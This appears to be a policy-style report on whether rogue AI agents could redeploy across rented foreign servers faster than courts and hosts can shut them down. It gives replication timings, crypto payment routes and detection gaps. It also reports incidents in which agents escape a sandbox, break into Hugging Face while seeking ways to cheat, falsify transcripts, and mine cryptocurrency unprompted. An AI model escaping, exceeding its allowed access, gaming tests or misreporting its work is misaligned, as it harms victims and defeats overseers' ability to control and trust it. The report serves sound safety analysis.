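# The speed of automated redeployment and the pace of cross-border legal action

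## Rogue agents, rented servers and who can switch them off

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with the software tools it has and observing the result. Ordinarily, a person or company starts the agent, pays its bills and can turn it off. A rogue agent is one that keeps acting without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for it. Switching it off is both a technical and a legal problem, because it would probably be running on a company's machine, which may be in a different country from the courts that want it stopped.

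In one hypothetical case, a rogue agent runs on a rented server in one country and uses it to break into hospital networks. The company that owns the server learns of this and closes the account. A copy of the agent, already in place on a server in a second country and paid for in cryptocurrency, continues the attacks. A prosecutor in the first country, who had nearly finished the papers for a court order against the first company, sets them aside and starts drafting a request to the second country's justice ministry. If the agent moves again before the ministry answers, she will have to start a third time.

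### What an agent needs in order to run

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three pieces of software. The model plans. The harness repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, a memory and access to outside services. This software needs a machine to run on, a network address to reach the internet, and money to pay for both. An instance is one running copy of an agent, on one machine or account. The host is the company that rents out the server.

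The model is by far the largest part of an agent, and who can stop the agent depends on where the model runs. An API-dependent agent calls a model run by another company through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The agent's own files are small enough to fit on almost any cheap server. A self-hosted agent carries its own model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and needs a machine able to run them.

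According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, and models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily watch them and shut them down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier system would first have to steal or recreate its weights and might then need far more hardware.

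Anyone can download a small open-weight model, and no model company can switch off an agent that runs on its own copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic on how little hardware a model needs. The researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, slowly. In a simulated network of eight machines, a larger open model, GLM-5.2, copied itself to all of them in four trials out of five, while smaller models completed single steps but could not combine them. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password; Nolan quotes the verdict that the experiment "was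 engineered to succeed". This is a fair objection about how likely such a spread is, but the model company would still have no way to stop one. An agent spread over hijacked television boxes would not even have a hosting company, as one on a rented server does, and the boxes' owners would not know about it.

Definitions of self-replication tend to describe self-hosted agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as replicating when it copies its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without supervision. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2025, divides the ability into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there. An API-dependent agent that sets up its few files on a new server has copied no weights, so it has not replicated under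 a definition that requires copying them. A prosecutor still faces a new instance at a new host, but she can contact the company that runs the model, because the agent stops working if that company closes its account.

Then there is money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as

E(R) ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(server) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

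where E(R) is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and the costs cover model use, outside tools, server rental and storage, payment fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives a homely illustration: a coding agent whose creator hands it $50 and walks away, and which wins a $40 job but pays for every step of the work in model fees.

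Qu and colleagues use the condition to sort agents into four levels. At level one, a human sponsor supplies everything the agent needs and can end it by withdrawing that support. At level two, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host or account, so closing that account can disable it no matter how much money it has. At level three, it can set up new instances and does not depend on any single server. At level four, it can also revise its own tools and code when conditions change. The agent in the prosecutor's case has the copying ability of level three.

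There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their own running costs. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, and an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Models have improved considerably since then, so the first figure is probably too low now. An agent that starts with ample funds also doesn't need to earn anything until they run out. People have already deliberately launched agents with wallets. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes Spore.fun, a project begun in 2024 whose agents issue crypto tokens to fund their running costs and breed successors. Some of those agents survived and others did not.

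### The parties able to act

Six kinds of party can take away something that an instance needs. Their reach differs between the two kinds of agent.

| Party | What it can withdraw | API-dependent agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model, where the developer runs it | Stops unless it can switch to another model | Unaffected once the weights are elsewhere |
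| Model API provider | The account through which the agent calls the model | Stops unless it can open another account | Unaffected |
| Host | The server | Instance stops | Instance stops, and a replacement machine must be able to run the model |
| Network carrier | The connection | Loses its model and its reach | Keeps computing but can reach nothing outside |
| Payment intermediary | The means to pay | Stops when credit runs out | Stops when the rent falls due |
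| State | Whatever it can compel the others to withdraw | Depends on who is within its jurisdiction | Depends on who is within its jurisdiction |

The developer and the API provider are often the same company. Even so, a strong system runs across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then set a goal of having shutdown procedures that run without human intervention in severe cases. Such a procedure can be very fast, but it works only on accounts and machines that OpenAI controls.

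The host is the party best placed to stop both kinds of agent at once. Its terms of service are a contract with the customer, and they include acceptable-use rules that allow it to suspend an account. It may also have checked the customer's identity before or during service, a process often called know-your-customer.

Restricting payments can constrain a rogue agent, though less than it first appears. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, but using one still means dealing with businesses that people run. Hu and Fangting expect control over ownerless agents to shift to those businesses, since issuers of stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency) can freeze funds and trading sites can refuse service. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. They add that an agent whose owner has died or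 vanished has no operator to subpoena.

### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper of 28 October 2026 (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues), ranks six possible responses from the most precise to the crudest. Each is carried out by a different actor and can fail in a different way.

1. Detection and monitoring, by the developer or by the deployer, the firm that puts the model to use. This fails if the system conceals its activity or if no one is watching closely enough.
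2. Voluntary disconnection from the network and cancellation of credentials, by the developer or the cloud provider. The agent may hold passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about.
3. Shutdown of the model by its developer. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. Shutdown of the facility by the data centre's operator, who may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised. A court order can deal with unwillingness, but it takes time.
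5. Compelled disconnection from the network, which falls to carriers, internet exchanges and the operators of shared data centres. Someone has to reach many private firms and block every path, and one missed path can keep the agent online. The legal powers are untested, or a poor fit, or both.
6. Disconnection from the electrical grid, by a utility, a grid operator or the government. Backup power may keep the building running, or the agent may be using computers outside US jurisdiction.

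So far only the lowest two rungs show signs of failing. Colgan and colleagues point to agents in testing that may be able to evade monitoring, and to agents that acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. They also warn against treating the rungs as independent, because a capable system could defeat several at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or feeding them false logs.

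In their own example of such a case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, while the firm's logs show nothing wrong. The model's developer has no operational control over the agent. An identity check would not help, because the customer is real and the host already knows who it is.

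The white paper deals with US domestic authority and mentions foreign servers only as a reason the last rung of its ladder might fail. If the server is abroad from the start, a developer can still cancel an API account, wherever the agent's small files are stored, and the foreign host can still choose to close the server. But an American court may be unable to force the host to do so, or may take much longer.

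### Orders, requests and suspensions

Much of the confusion about "shutting down" an agent comes from treating three different acts as one. A binding order is a command from a court or authority to someone within its jurisdiction, with penalties for disobedience. It ordinarily names a particular respondent and a particular action. A standing order is a court order that can be extended to new servers or addresses without a new case.

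Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to use its legal powers on the requesting state's behalf. The request does not by itself bind the hosting company. The receiving state decides under its own law whether to issue an order. States and companies can shorten this process by agreeing on an emergency protocol before any incident, setting out who may ask whom to do what, on what evidence and by when.

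A hosting company can suspend an account voluntarily, without an order from a court or ministry. It reads a complaint, looks at the account and closes it under the terms of service. The process is much the same across borders, and an email from a security researcher may be as effective as one from a prosecutor, though the host may ignore either.

The three acts run at different speeds, which can be compared using three terms. Redeployment time is how long an agent takes to start working again on another server after losing or leaving one. Takedown time runs from an instance's start to its shutdown and covers detection, decision, transmission and compliance. Legal latency is the part of takedown time spent obtaining, transmitting and enforcing a legal order.

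### The asymmetry argument

Software can set up a new server at any hour, but a legal order must pass through investigators, lawyers and judges, and each border adds more of them. Colgan and colleagues find that US officials could not lawfully cut an agent's power quickly even within the United States. If an agent can redeploy faster than the authorities can take down its servers, each order will reach a server the agent has already left, and the authorities can win every case without stopping it. The white paper acknowledges in a footnote that pulling the plug is unlikely to work where a system can re-establish itself before anyone detects it and issues an order. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race between starting instances and taking them down.

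The argument holds only if several conditions are met together. The agent must survive the loss of its server, so it needs either a warning or another copy already in place. It must find a new host that will take its money, and pass any identity check that host applies. Its other supports must survive too, because an API-dependent agent that has lost its model account and cannot get another gains nothing by renting more servers. The authorities must need a new legal act for each server, and have no way to act against something the instances share, such as a wallet. Shutting down a server must also require legal action at all. If a host closes an account an hour after a telephone call, legal latency is zero, and the time the agent has to move depends only on how quickly it is detected and how quickly the host decides to act.

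Nobody has yet documented an agent that meets all these conditions. When Sourbut (2026) sorted the year's incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* on 9 October 2026, full escape, in which an agent sustains itself outside anyone's control, was still hypothetical. Agents had by then broken out of test environments and broken into other people's systems. Later accounts do not report full escape either. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, still treated self-replication as a future development. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, traced the year's headlines to a containment failure, a misconfigured evaluation, a weakness in how a coding tool trusted its host machine, and a controlled study.

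Some writers reject the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra: "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do." The objection has some merit for the incidents of 2026, since the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, and a known organisation was answerable for each test. But the definition used here depends on authorisation, not motive, because a host that finds an unauthorised program on its server has the same decision to make whether the program is pursuing its own goal or following a forgotten instruction.

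The lack of a documented escape is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued on 3 December that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. An agent that escaped quietly and paid its server bills on time would be among the hardest to detect.

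## How quickly software can set itself up on a new server abroad

Since nobody has documented a rogue agent living on rented servers, nobody has timed one moving between them. An estimate of its redeployment time has to come from the separate steps of a move, some of which people have timed in other settings. There are five steps, and when they follow one another the total is

T = t(pay) + t(provision) + t(transfer) + t(start) + t(reconnect)

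Paying ends when the new host counts the payment as received. In provisioning, the host's system picks a machine, installs an operating system and assigns a network address. The agent's files then travel to the machine. Starting up means installing any other software the agent needs and launching it. A self-hosted agent also has to load its weights into memory. Reconnecting means regaining access to whatever the old instance used, such as its wallet, its model account or other machines under its control.

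The ranges below are rough estimates. They assume a host that takes orders automatically and does not ask who the customer is.

| Step | API-dependent agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Seconds to about an hour | Seconds to about an hour |
| Provisioning | A minute or two | Minutes if a suitable machine is free, much longer if none is |
| Transferring files | Under a second | About 16 minutes for 119 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second |
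| Starting up | A few minutes | Perhaps 5 to 30 minutes |
| Reconnecting | Seconds to about an hour | Seconds to about an hour |

Crossing a border adds very little time to these steps. A signal travels from Canada to India and back in a fraction of a second, and an automated ordering system works much the same for a foreign customer as for a local one. An agent can also start the steps before a shutdown. If it has already rented and loaded a spare machine, it has only the last step left when it loses the original, though it pays rent on both in the meantime.

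### Paying without a named owner

A cryptocurrency wallet is a pair of keys: a public one, which yields an address that can receive money, and a private one, which signs payments from that address. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) notes that a key pair is all anyone needs to get an address, and that one individual can create many. Software can generate a pair almost instantly, and no institution has to approve it, whereas a bank checks the identity of the person or company that holds an account. The network checks only that the right key signed the payment, so it makes no difference whether a person or a program holds the key.

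A cryptocurrency wallet without a named owner can still leave a trail, because addresses and amounts are usually public. Governments can also exert some control at exchanges, as Marino and Juels point out, but an agent that is paid in cryptocurrency and spends it directly on servers has less need to use them.

How long a payment takes depends on the network and on how cautious the host is. Bitcoin adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, so a host that waits for one block waits about ten minutes on average, and one that follows the traditional six-block rule waits about an hour. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, but a payment takes roughly 15 minutes to become practically irreversible. Lightning Network payments usually finish within seconds because two parties first lock up some bitcoin in a shared channel, then pay each other by exchanging signed messages, and only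 occasionally need to settle on the main blockchain.

Several companies are also removing the checkout page. A payment standard called x402 is named after web status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's early designers included but hardly anyone used. When a program requests something from a website, the site replies with code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the site checks the payment and delivers. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, most of this money moves in stablecoins. They think very small payments failed with human customers because deciding whether each web page was worth a few cents was too much trouble, whereas an agent can apply a spending rule. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) announced open-source tools that let agents pay over Lightning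 without identifying themselves. Such tools can cut payment to seconds, but only at a host that accepts them.

Software can rent servers with bitcoin without using a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of servers that shares freely licensed videos and follows fixed rules. Every 12 hours, each server checks its bitcoin balance and how many days of rent it can afford. If its lease is running out, it extends it. If it can pay for a new server and still keep enough for its own rent (90 days by default), it buys one and installs a copy of its software there. A server whose lease is about to expire sends its remaining money to the known server with the highest balance. A person only has to start the first server.

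The real program ran against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, so no actual money or servers changed hands. A fleet that began with €10,000 and earned nothing grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, adding 268 and losing 190.

EternalSeedBox would be slow to respond to court action, because it makes decisions only twice a day and replaces a lost server only when another server has money to spare. Its shared code repository is another weakness. Every server checks the repository each minute and installs whatever it finds, so whoever controls the repository controls all the servers. Dogariu and Pouwelse say that a system for users to vote on changes is in development.

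At least one AI agent has reportedly done something similar with real money. In 2026, the wallet company Alby publicised an agent that had started a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure over Lightning. Alby calls this an experiment, and the agent was a developer's personal assistant, so someone was responsible for it. Such reports are also hard to verify. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of agents that invest in cryptocurrency, points out that a wallet's public record shows which transactions took place, but not whether software made them on its own or a person signed them.

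### Moving kilobytes and moving weights

The time to send a file is

t = 8S / B

where S is the file's size in bytes, B is the bandwidth in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The table applies this to four sizes. The first is the set of instruction files in the criminal case below, and the third is the larger of the models that copied themselves in the experiment after it. The second assumes two bytes for each parameter and the last assumes one.

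| What moves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text files | 5 kilobytes | 0.4 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.004 milliseconds |
| Weights, 27 billion parameters | 54 gigabytes | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Weights, 122 billion parameters | 119 gigabytes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
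| Weights, 5 trillion parameters | 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

Real transfers take longer, because links are shared and disks can be slower than the network. Opening a connection takes far longer than transferring the text files. The weights of the 122-billion-parameter model are about 24 million times larger than those files, so bandwidth strongly affects how long a self-hosted agent takes to redeploy but hardly matters for an agent that relies on an API.

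### Six minutes for a criminal's control server

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* gives the best timing so far of an AI tool setting up a server outside a test. The security company obtained more than 200 session logs, covering 19 March to 21 April 2026, from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini CLI, a tool that lets a model write and run commands. He controlled eight computers at a dental clinic through a control server, which passes instructions to hacked computers and collects the results. Security software had started to block the connections this setup relied on, so he decided to replace the setup.

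At 12:42, a man told an AI to study the migration notes. By 12:48, the new control server was running, and the AI had fixed the errors without his help. He took a break, and when he returned at 14:20, the AI reported that none of the clinic's computers had connected. At 15:12, it worked out that the old server was still running and receiving some of the traffic. He switched the old server off, and by 15:22 all the computers were connected.

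The server was up in six minutes, but the whole operation took 2 hours 40 minutes. Trend Micro says the later debugging took ten minutes, but that counts only the time from diagnosis to repair. Counted from the man's return, it took 62 minutes. Without the hour and a half between the server's start and his return, the move took about 68 minutes, which is probably the fairer number for an agent that never takes breaks. The delay in this case came from an old server that was still running, a problem that a takedown would have removed.

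In this case, three plain-text files totaling four printed pages held everything a new AI session needed to rebuild the control server. By Trend Micro's count, the AI wrote all the code, ran all the commands and did 90% of the troubleshooting, while the man typed 11% of the text in the logs.

But a person, not a rogue agent, decided to move, gave the instruction and switched off the old machine. The six minutes cover only part of the redeployment time, because Trend Micro's timeline has no step for renting or paying for the new server. The software that moved was an ordinary program. The AI that did the work depended throughout on Google's model, and Google could have closed the account. The model had already refused one of his requests, for a program that would spread by itself through a network, and when he could not get around such refusals he gave up and turned to something else.

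### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research timed a self-hosted agent as it copied itself between countries. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the experiment. The researchers rented four cloud machines, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They put a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the Canadian machine and gave it one instruction. The other three machines each ran a web application with a different deliberate weakness. At each stage, the agent broke into the next machine, copied its weights and harness there, started the copy and passed on the original instruction so that the copy could continue to the next country. No person intervened. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, which is within the 30 to 60 minutes per copy that the researchers report more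 generally.

That timing comes from a single completed chain, so it shows how fast a chain can go but very little about how often one would succeed. The success rates come from more than 1,000 other runs, most of them on simulated networks. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts at a single copy. If each stage of a chain independently had that one-in-three chance, three copies in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts and refused a further 77 times. When the researchers continued from its successful copies, the success rate fell to 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third.

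Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did in a third of its attempts. These models had no access to their own weights, so their task was to copy those of the larger Qwen model. The results measure skill at that task and do not mean that Claude or GPT could have moved itself to a new machine. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably succeed more often on the same test.

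The targets were easy, however. Each had one known kind of flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the instruction specified which machine to attack. The researchers also made sure that every target had a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model. They think the main obstacle for a real agent would probably be finding such a machine on the open internet that was also reachable and badly protected.

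In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the published weights from a public website instead of copying them from the old machine. An agent whose model is public can therefore recover its weights, the largest part of itself, even if the host shuts down the old server without warning. Something must still be running elsewhere to start the recovery.

Neither case includes a time for the agent renting a server. Trend Micro's timeline omits the rental, and Palisade supplied the machines itself. Neither agent earned its own money or paid a host from its own cryptocurrency wallet. With typical times added for these missing steps, an API-dependent agent could plausibly have a new server running in about ten minutes if payment is fast, or in a little over an hour if the host waits for six Bitcoin blocks. For a self-hosted agent of the size Palisade tested, about an hour is a reasonable estimate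 once a machine is available. Reconnecting could add up to another hour in either case.

### Tests of agents obtaining compute

Evaluations of whether agents can obtain machines have mostly tested one part of the process at a time. In RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, the best models were good at navigating hosting companies' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity-check task completely. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites later results from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate without prompting.

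In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still described replication onto outside machines as beyond current models, based on RepliBench and its identity-check result. That was already out of date for the copying itself, which Palisade's agent had done in May. But models may still be unable to buy a server from a host that checks customers' identities.

In another test, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* examined whether agents would think of moving at all. The agents had to keep a service available on a cluster of machines while an automatic process kept shrinking the service's deployment. The right response was to set up a separate deployment that the process would not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs, the best result. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 14 never did it, and many of those kept adding copies inside the shrinking deployment. The models were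 mostly from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. The agents were also given the cluster, so the test doesn't show whether they could have bought one.

None of these evaluations had an agent earn money, get past a host's checks, rent a machine abroad with that money and move there, so the estimates above only describe how fast a move would be if nothing blocked it.

### What slows an agent down

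Identity checks are the most obvious obstacle. A wallet lets an agent pay without a bank, but it doesn't help with a host that requires a passport or a video call. The agent may then need a person's help, a stolen identity or a different host, and finding any of these could take far longer than the ten minutes estimated above.

An agent that breaks into machines, as Palisade's did, avoids both the payment and the identity check, but it faces other delays. It has to find a vulnerable machine, and the machine's owner has good reason to remove it.

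A shortage of GPUs affects only self-hosted agents. The smaller Palisade models each needed one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the largest needed two of the newer H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. Those prices are low, but GPUs aren't always available, and large cloud companies commonly limit how many a new account can rent without further approval. This obstacle is shrinking as capable models get smaller. According to Palisade, both of its smaller models are within the size range that a high-end consumer graphics card can run.

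Minimum rental periods make frequent moves expensive. If a machine costs p per hour, the shortest rental is m hours and the agent stays s hours before it has to leave, each hour of running costs

p × max(1, m / s)

An agent that rents an A100 by the hour and moves once a day pays $24 to $48 a day. If every host required 30 days' rent in advance, the same agent would pay $720 to $1,440 a day. A takedown would then cost it most of a month's rent, even if it was running again within the hour. The requirement would add little to an API-dependent agent's expenses. It could move every day between servers that cost $5 a month and spend $5 a day on rent, which might well be less than its model fees.

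Unreliable income is an obstacle that takes longer to have an effect. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together. Small mistakes early in a long task also tend to build up, because the agent keeps working from its own earlier output. But running costs are falling quickly, and some systems reportedly run for about a dollar an hour.

An agent that starts with $10,000 could rent a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour for roughly seven to fourteen months. If it earned too little, it would eventually run out of money and stop, but until then its low income would barely affect how fast it could move to a new server.

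## The time it takes to find the agent and its host

Before a prosecutor can serve an order to switch off a server, someone has to notice the harm and identify the company that rents the server out. If finding the server takes weeks, a court that answers within an hour saves little time. This is a serious objection to blaming the law for a rogue agent's head start.

The time before anyone can act has four parts:

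D = t(notice) + t(recognise) + t(locate) + t(tie)

The noticing stage ends when a victim realises something is wrong, and the recognising stage ends when investigators conclude that an autonomous agent is responsible. Locating ends when they know which machine the agent uses and who hosts it. Tying the agent to that machine ends when they have enough evidence of the connection to persuade a host or a judge.

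These parts can overlap, and some cases don't need all of them. A host can close an account for breaking into hospitals without knowing whether a person or a program did it. Recognizing an agent matters more for the next steps, because investigators then know to look for other copies and for a company supplying the model. Locating the agent can also be quick. If it attacks directly from its rented server, the victim's logs contain the server's network address, and investigators can usually find out from public registers within minutes which company holds that address. It takes much longer when the agent works through other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

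### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes that were supposed to be cut off from the open internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They got out through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material about the test.

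*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company's later timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

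| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 00:06: agents reach the public internet | |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud company | 02:28: first action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | | 04:38: a production machine gives up internal data. 16:07: agents run their own commands there |
| 13 July | | Security staff cut the agents' access. 14:14: last recovered action |
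| 16 July | | Announces an attack by an autonomous agent, model unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | 12:03: a monitoring tool raises an alert. 17:37: responders begin stopping the test | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
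| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The accounts disagree on a few details. In Hugging Face's account, the agents were running commands on the Modal customer's application at 04:01 on 9 July, four and a half hours earlier than in OpenAI's account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July.

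The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions over four and a half days, starting before the agents reached Hugging Face. About 12,700 of those actions fall on 11 to 13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Some short retellings therefore need some correction, as they give about 17,000 actions over a weekend, then five days before anyone knew whose agents they were. The Decoder put all the actions into two and a half days. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its own wording on the duration.

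The five days are the gap between the two companies' announcements. Attribution came on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in and about a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July and could not establish why, so the effect of the cutoff is also a little unclear.

### Where the nine days went

Hugging Face took at most two and a half days to notice the intrusion. It does not give the hour, but it wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its security systems had produced signals over the weekend. According to noze, nobody connected them during the attack, and Knostic, a security company, reports that the alerts had the wrong urgency level. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

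Recognising an agent took three more days at most. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack logs and did in hours what would usually take days. It lost some time at first because Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, the commercial models it tried first, refused much of the work over the many attack commands in the logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. The logs contained names from the test and comments that read like an agent's reasoning, but Hugging Face could not tell which model had produced them.

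Hugging Face found one machine fairly quickly. It traced the attack to the Modal customer's application and retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while still fighting the intrusion. But the agents were running at OpenAI. They used the Modal machine as a base and passed instructions and results through ordinary public websites, including more than a hundred single-use addresses. Shutting down the Modal machine would have removed that base without stopping any of the agents.

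The companies discovered the connection to OpenAI almost by accident. On 19 July, OpenAI was investigating what looked like a separate attack on its own systems. The next day, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server, and both companies had found the same outside storage account. Once they compared their findings, they connected the two incidents in less than a day. They had been in touch about the breach three days earlier, but neither had noticed the connection.

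Both companies had good reason to cooperate. Schneier thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The conversation that settled the matter might then have happened much later or not at all.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the agents' message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI's delay was partly due to its staff's judgement, because they had seen the warning signs and thought the problem was contained.

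### What a host can see

The Modal case shows how little a hosting company may notice. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a customer had left the application open to the public internet. The agents ran their commands inside that customer's rented space and did not breach Modal's platform or the barriers between its customers, so Modal's security staff had no break-in to find. The application existed to run other people's code, so it was normal for strange programs to start and stop on it.

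An agent that rents its own server would be even harder to identify. The host can see payments, processor use, the amount of traffic and the addresses the server communicates with, but it usually can't read encrypted traffic. An API-dependent agent sends frequent requests to a model company, as thousands of legitimate businesses do. A self-hosted agent downloads a large file and keeps a GPU busy, which is normal use of a rented GPU. One lesson Knostic lists from the July incident is that legitimate agent use and an attack look alike.

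A host that inspects a customer's server may find clearer evidence, but it needs a reason to look. Many customers would object to routine inspection, and some hosts promise not to do it. So the first warning will often come from a victim who can't identify the customer, and the host, which can, won't know about the harm until someone reports it.

### Connecting a server to an agent

To persuade a careful host or a judge, a complaint has to connect the harm to the server at a particular time. An IP address alone is weak evidence, because hosts reassign addresses and many customers can share one. Matching records from the agent and its victim are much stronger evidence. Hugging Face had these once it could compare commands in the agents' logs with events in its own.

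The complaint also has to show who controls the server. Neither the Modal customer nor the owner of the storage account was the attacker. The agents had found the storage account's password in a public archive of leaked text. A host that closes an account like that stops the misuse but also cuts off an innocent customer, so a judge would probably want to know whether changing the password would be enough.

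To prove that a server runs the agent itself, investigators would look for its instruction files, its harness, its model weights or the keys to its wallet. Any of these could also link a later server to the same agent. In July, shared credentials and a shared storage account provided that link.

Such evidence can be hard to read. The agents scrambled much of what they sent, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, adds that the records were full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malicious software. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors read, so the two findings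 may concern different records.

### ROME and the firewall

In another incident, the alarm came from the training machines' own cloud firewall, which checks traffic in and out. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that during training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, although nobody had told it to do either.

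Finding the host took no time, because the firewall monitored machines the team already controlled. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes one system that sends out training tasks and another that runs them in sandboxes. The team could use records from both to look for the run that made a suspicious connection, without asking another company or a court.

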